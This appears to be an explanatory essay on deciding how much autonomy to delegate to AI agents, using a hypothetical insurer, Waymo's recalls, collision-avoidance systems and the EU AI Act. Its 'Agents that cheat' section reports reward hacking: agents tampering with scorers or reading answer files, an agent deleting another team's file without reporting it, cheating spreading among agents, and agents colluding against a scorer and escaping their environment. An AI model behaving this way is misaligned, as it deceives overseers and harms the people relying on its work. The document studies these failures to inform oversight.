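The reject option assumes that the insurer can absorb the loss from an error and move on to the next claim, but some errors are irreversible. Most learning algorithms try every kind of action and keep what works. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this approach is hopeless when such errors are possible. They imagine an agent with two untried actions, one that brings high rewards forever and one that brings low rewards forever. The agent can't find out which is which without risking permanent failure.

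One solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, a person or trusted program that can show it what to do. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed such an agent in 2020. It keeps a list of possible descriptions of the world, weighs them by the evidence, and picks the action whose worst result under any plausible description is best. Sometimes it lets the mentor act instead. They proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less often over time. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also very probably avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before.

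The proof assumes that the true description is on the agent's list. This is a serious obstacle for the battery, because the danger may be one that nobody has listed. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) notes that methods of this type also need calculations that may be impractical in complicated settings.

Plaut and colleagues replace the list with a measure of similarity. Their agent asks the mentor about unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what earlier answers have taught it. They make three main assumptions:

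- The mentor is available whenever the agent asks, and its way of choosing does not change.
- What the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and the agent can measure how similar two situations are.
- The mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known family of methods that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.

Under these assumptions, given enough time, the agent's total chance of causing a catastrophe gets arbitrarily close to the mentor's, while the share of decisions where it asks the mentor falls towards zero. A low chance of catastrophe per decision would not be enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe on each decision gets through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe only 37% of the time.

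Plaut and colleagues prove that without the third assumption, an agent in the worst case must either ask the mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. Plaut and colleagues measure how far the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's over *T* decisions. Their upper limit on this shortfall grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features needed to describe a situation. To halve the limit on the average shortfall per decision, the agent needs 2²ⁿ⁺² times as many decisions, which is 16 times as many with one feature and about 4 million times with ten. These are worst cases, and a real agent may learn much faster, but the theorem alone gives little assurance to an insurer whose claims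 differ in dozens of ways.

Sorting problems by familiarity is still useful, though it differs from sorting them by kind. An agent of this type would ask about its first kit car, even though windscreens are rule-bound, and would stop asking about hidden leaks once it had seen enough of them. The battery is difficult because the agent has to decide whether a home battery is more like a car battery or a gas boiler, and the underwriter who acts as its mentor doesn't know the right price either. The guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the underwriter, so if the underwriter would insure 50,000 batteries with the same hidden defect, the agent may too.

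### Limits that anyone can check

With a confidence threshold or a mentor, the insurer relies on the agent to recognise when it can't handle a problem. Makers of driverless cars also set external limits. A car's operational design domain consists of the conditions its makers designed it to drive in, such as the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) gives these limits for the company's robotaxis in California. Within a mapped area, the cars may use every type of road at any hour, in rain or fog, but may not drive without a person when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping somewhere safe.

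Anyone with a map and a weather report can check most of these limits without judging how difficult the driving is. Companies can also tighten them quickly. In spring 2026, after Waymo found that its cars might drive into flooded lanes, it restricted the cars further in bad weather and updated their maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

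Construction zones were harder to handle, and Waymo's statement does not mention them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the zones, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

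The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software again. Days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes. The department also cited a car that had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic.

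Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five regions that had them but continued rides on city streets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed two recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recall for closed lanes had no remedy yet. Waymo said those incidents involved no injuries or crashes. The recall for manual traffic control followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

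The rule against driving into a closed lane is very clear, so the matching rule would give a car wide authority. The cars failed partly because they didn't always recognise that a lane was closed. A car that misses the cones has no sign that it has left its permitted conditions, so it doesn't stop. The ban on freeways works because a car can tell a freeway from a street far more reliably than an open lane from a closed one, but it also stops freeway trips that would have met no roadworks. Planned closures are an intermediate case, because Waymo can add them to its maps in advance, but the maps won't show cones that a crew has just put out.

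The ban does not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Potter notes that Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than people have over comparable driving. But that figure is an average across all of the company's driverless miles, so the cars could still have a serious weakness in one uncommon situation.

The insurer could set similar limits for its agent, letting it settle a windscreen claim alone only if the car is on the schedule, the sum is below $2,000, the policy is more than 30 days old and no lawyer has written to the insurer. A simple program could check all four conditions before the agent sees the claim. The 30-day limit is a substitute for knowing whether the glass cracked before the policy began, which is hard to observe. Like the freeway ban, it will delay some honest customers and miss a driver who reports an old crack on day 31.

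The insurer can find out what its limits miss by having a person check a random sample of the claims the agent settled alone. In the example with 1,000 claims, an agent that judges itself accurately keeps 900 and gets 27 of them wrong, or 3%. A random sample of 100 of those 900 claims has about a 96% chance of including at least one error. If the agent is overconfident and keeps all 1,000 claims, it gets 67 wrong, and a sample of 100 will typically contain about seven errors instead of the three the insurer expected.

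## Stakes, reversibility, speed and the agent's own conduct

The $2,000 ceiling that the insurer might set for its windscreen agent limits what a mistake can cost, regardless of how clear the rules are. The fourth premise of the matching rule is that features such as the cost of a mistake never overturn the ranking of problems from rule-bound to uncertain. We can test this premise by comparing decisions of the same kind to see whether they deserve the same autonomy.

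### What a mistake costs

Suppose the insurer cancels any policy whose premium is more than 30 days late. Cancelling a policy is then as rule-bound as paying for a windscreen, but a household whose bank misdirected the payment may lose its cover a week before a fire. Choosing a photograph for the insurer's website is ambiguous, with no right answer, but a bad choice loses only a few sales and anyone can replace the picture.

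Let *e* be the chance that the agent makes a mistake and *d* the chance that someone notices in time to undo it. If the loss is *u* when someone undoes the mistake and *L* when no one does, the expected loss from each decision is *e*[*du* + (1 − *d*)*L*]. The figures in the table are invented.

| Decision | Kind of problem | *e* | *d* | *u* | *L* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a windscreen | Rule-bound | 1% | 50% | $20 | $400 | $2.10 |
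| Choose a photograph | Ambiguous | 30% | 90% | $20 | $500 | $20.40 |
| Cancel a policy | Rule-bound | 1% | 50% | $20 | $20,000 | $100.10 |

If a person can check a decision for $30 and catch every mistake, the insurer should have someone approve the cancellations and leave the photographs to the agent. Under the matching rule, the insurer would instead have someone check the photographs and leave the cancellations to the agent.

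A reversible mistake can still do lasting harm if no one notices it in time. Michigan could refund the people whom MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud, but some had already lost their homes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents that users posted online. A language model judged that 79% involved no real damage or a recoverable loss, and that 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. These are not failure rates, because people choose what to complain about, but a principal who judged agents by the typical complaint would overlook the few most serious ones.

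Reversibility can also change within a single piece of work. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, describes an agent that helps staff answer customers' questions about bills. It reads the account, drafts a reply and suggests where to send the case, and a person does the rest. If someone then adds a one-click button to send the draft, or lets the agent update the account itself, the customer's question is the same but the agent's mistakes become the company's commitments. Holmström recommends that each workflow have a written record of what the agent may do, what evidence it needs first and when it must stop, and that managers make a new decision each time its permissions grow.

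Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil similarly count a coding agent's changes to a program as reversible, because the software keeps every earlier version, but not an agent's commands to a chemical plant. Programming can therefore be safer to delegate than running a plant, even when it is much less predictable.

A principal can sometimes make a decision more reversible without learning anything new about the problem. The insurer could sell battery cover by the month at $500 instead of by the year at $6,000. If the yearly chance of a fire turns out to be 10%, the insurer would then lose about $333 per battery before it could change the price, instead of $4,000. However, 100 batteries would have less than one fire a month on average, so the insurer might take many months to notice that the price was too low. Monthly cover also wouldn't protect the insurer if one defect caused hundreds of fires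 in the same week.

### Two frameworks that include stakes

Some recent advice to managers already takes stakes into account. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from a business research centre, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity means how far the data leave the answer open, so the insurer's disputed clause and its new battery would both count as highly ambiguous. Risk means the consequences of being wrong, including how hard they are to reverse. Its examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents.

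| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate, while a person watches for patterns. Example: picking which customers a marketing campaign should reach | Consequential: let AI act within guardrails, while people monitor it and handle exceptions. Example: changing a customer's phone plan |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: let staff experiment with AI and judge the results. Example: inventing campaign ideas | Strategic: executives define the problem and lead, with AI in support. Example: balancing demand and capacity in the network |

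The matching rule depends only on the rows of this table. MIT CISR also uses the columns, so it encourages experiments with AI on ambiguous problems where errors do little harm, and asks for guardrails and a named risk owner on well-defined problems where errors do serious harm. One New Zealand, for instance, decided that it must never give a customer a wrong price, and used that limit to decide which customer requests an agent may handle alone. It also introduces each agent to a small group of customers first.

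The company's practice fits the matrix only loosely. Its agents answer customers directly in its app, a consequential use, and resolve more than 60% of their questions. Yet marketing staff still review the customer lists that another agent draws up for campaigns before they are used, although this work is routine and low-risk. MIT CISR explains that many companies keep people closely involved until they gain confidence in an agent. That is sensible, but it means that experience with an agent can outweigh both ambiguity and risk in deciding how closely people supervise it.

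The matrix is based on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law. Interviews can show how managers divide decisions and why, but not whether companies that divide them this way make better decisions than others. MIT CISR reports no such comparison. It does report that an agent cut the time needed to pick customers for a campaign by 60%, but that figure measures speed, not whether the agent picked the right customers.

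A framework from ETH Zurich adds two more features. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) ask whether a problem is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. They also ask what knowledge the company has recorded in a form AI can use. The answers determine whether the AI system, a person or both should be in charge.

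They apply this to two decisions they observed in manufacturing companies. The first is inspecting the paint on car parts. This is routine, has a clear goal, allows only two answers (accept or reject) and leaves room for mistakes, so the AI system decides. If the part is new, the system still decides but a person checks its work. The second is choosing where to build a factory in a new geopolitical situation. The goal is clear, but the problem is not routine, there are many possible sites and a mistake is very costly. AI can screen sites and challenge people's reasoning, but Marx and colleagues think it probably should not take over the decision.

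These cases can't show which feature matters most, because the paint job is routine, narrow and forgiving, while the factory is none of these. Both have clear goals, so the matching rule would give the same advice for each. A decision like the insurer's cancellations would be a more useful test, because it is routine and narrow but unforgiving.

Such decisions may be common. Marx and colleagues mention in passing that where an error can spread quickly, as in a chemical plant, companies usually write standard procedures to prevent it. High stakes therefore lead people to make problems rule-bound. A principal who then treats rule-bound problems as safe to delegate would give agents the most authority in some of the places where mistakes do the most harm. Companies that write such procedures usually add other checks too, but the matching rule gives no reason to keep them.

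### When there is no time to ask

The Cynefin Company would leave chaotic situations to human judgement, but people can only exercise judgement if they have time. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or fixated on a target. The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s this way between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

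The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard without asking the pilot, who can override it. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes third because a system that disrupted normal flying could itself cause accidents.

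Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. One pilot was a student who fainted in a high-speed turn and came round when the aircraft was already recovering. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots and can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to make when the pilot is unconscious. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

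A defender of Cynefin could reply that this emergency isn't chaotic, because the laws of flight and the height of the mountain are known and only the pilot is confused. That seems right, so an urgent problem can still be rule-bound.

Stock market crashes are a harder case for the defender, because often nobody knows why prices are falling. American exchanges automatically stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. These halts depend only on the size of the fall, not its cause. They carry out the first step of Cynefin's sequence for chaos, which is to act before trying to make sense of things, and give people time for the remaining steps.

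The record of trading halts is mixed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The US market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020. On three of those days, the S&P 500 closed below the level that had triggered the halt, though nobody knows how far it would have fallen otherwise. In January 2016, China introduced halts at market moves of 5% and 7%, then abandoned them within a week after they had closed the market early on two days. Many observers believed that traders were rushing to sell before the next halt.

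Both systems have very narrow authority: one can pull an aircraft up and the other can stop trading, and then a person takes over. An insurer could similarly let its agent pause sales of battery policies until a manager arrives. Suppose the agent sells ten policies an hour overnight, and several fires occur on the same evening. If a defect has raised the yearly chance of a claim to 10%, the insurer loses $4,000 on each policy, or $320,000 by the time a manager arrives eight hours later. If the fires are a coincidence and the chance is still 1%, each policy earns $5,000. Most customers would come back in the morning, but if a quarter did not, pausing would lose 20 sales worth $100,000 in total. The agent should therefore stop selling if it thinks a defect is more than about 24% likely.

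The battery is the insurer's most uncertain problem, and the agent should act on it without waiting for approval. But it needs the authority to stop, not the authority to raise the price, rewrite the policy or cancel cover for existing customers.

### Agents that cheat

So far, the agent has been trying to do what the insurer wants, but agents sometimes cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often they do. Cheating, also called reward hacking, includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

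Gray Swan put 20 models through the same 25 scenarios several times each. These are some of the results.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the kind of problem can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. A principal who correctly sorted all 25 scenarios into rule-bound, ambiguous and uncertain would still not know which agent to trust with them. Small gaps in the ranking mean little because the uncertainty is wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for it. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

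Models that cheat less don't necessarily behave better in other ways. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but they were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads. An insurer whose agent opens emails from strangers needs a model that both avoids cheating and resists such instructions.

In the delegation model, a tendency to cheat is a kind of bias, since the agent aims for a good score rather than what the principal wants. This bias is awkward because it makes the results look better. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the puzzles honestly only 26.1% of the time. In many of the other passes, they had looked up a published answer or read it from the testing system's files.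 A principal who relied on the pass rate would overestimate the models' ability by more than half.

This complicates the finding that AI does best where it can check its work, because a check also gives an agent something to cheat. A proof checker is very hard to cheat, but an agent could raise a count of claims closed within a day by closing claims without settling them. Rule-bound work is the easiest to grade by such counts, and it is also where the matching rule gives agents the widest authority.

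Telling agents not to cheat helps a good deal. The strictest instructions in Kouremetis's experiment, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tests by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system itself, which suggests that listing forbidden methods may push some agents towards methods that are harder to detect. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the resulting rates as minimums because the model may miss some cases.

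An agent's conduct also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that shared a record of one another's work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated. Of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had previously seen a successful cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat.

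So an insurer can't test one agent alone and assume that fifty of them will behave as well together. It would need to test them as a group and delete any rejected cheat from their shared record, not just mark it wrong. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the scorer of a cybersecurity test. Some escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

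### How European law sorts AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their use and the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It classes as high-risk the AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe, along with AI for a list of sensitive purposes that includes hiring, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Companies that supply or use high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and arrange human oversight.

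This ranks cases differently from the matching rule. Pricing a life policy is on the high-risk list, even though insurers' centuries of records on how long people live make it close to a textbook case of known probabilities. Property insurance isn't on the list, so the home battery is left out despite its deep uncertainty. The lawmakers were concerned about people who can't get affordable cover, not about insurers that misjudge a fire. Insuring the battery could still bankrupt the insurer, so a principal can't rely on the legal category alone to decide how much autonomy to give an agent.

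The kind of task does matter for one exemption from the high-risk category. A listed system can qualify if it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a person's assessment, unless it profiles individuals. The Act also applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that simply runs rules written by people. A program like Robodebt might therefore fall outside the Act, even though decisions about benefits are on the list.

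The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026. A postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Skills that people stop practising

The Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent to do so, but they may lose that competence if the system does the work for years. Marx and colleagues call the loss of skills and knowledge through automation "uninvention", and Holmström warns that people can remain formally accountable while gradually becoming less able to step in, though neither offers measurements.

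In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel during some examinations. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

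Loss of skill is easy to miss because it can build up even when each decision to delegate is sound. Suppose the insurer's claims handlers decide ten types of claim, with 100 claims of each type a year, and a wrong decision costs $1,000. Each type delegated to the agent saves $5,000 a year, but the handlers get less practice, which adds half a percentage point to their error rate on the claims they still decide. Delegating the first type leads to 4.5 more mistakes a year among the other 900 claims. Those mistakes cost $4,500, so delegating is worthwhile. Each further type adds a smaller cost because fewer claims remain with the handlers, so delegating it is worthwhile too.

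After nine such decisions, the insurer saves $45,000 a year, and the handlers make only 4.5 more mistakes a year on the last 100 claims. But if the supplier withdraws the agent, or the insurer catches it cheating, the handlers have to go back to deciding all 1,000 claims, with an error rate 4.5 percentage points higher than before. The extra mistakes cost $45,000 in the first year, as much as the agent used to save, and the insurer also has to find people to do the work. A manager who approved a single type of claim would not have seen this cost, because it depends on all nine decisions.

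Marx and colleagues suggest that AI systems should occasionally return work to people even when the systems could do it themselves. The insurer might send handlers one windscreen claim in twenty, chosen at random, and compare their decisions with the agent's. This would keep the handlers in practice, even though the matching rule implies that a person adds nothing to such a simple claim. The insurer would also learn how good the handlers still are, which it needs to know before relying on them to take over.
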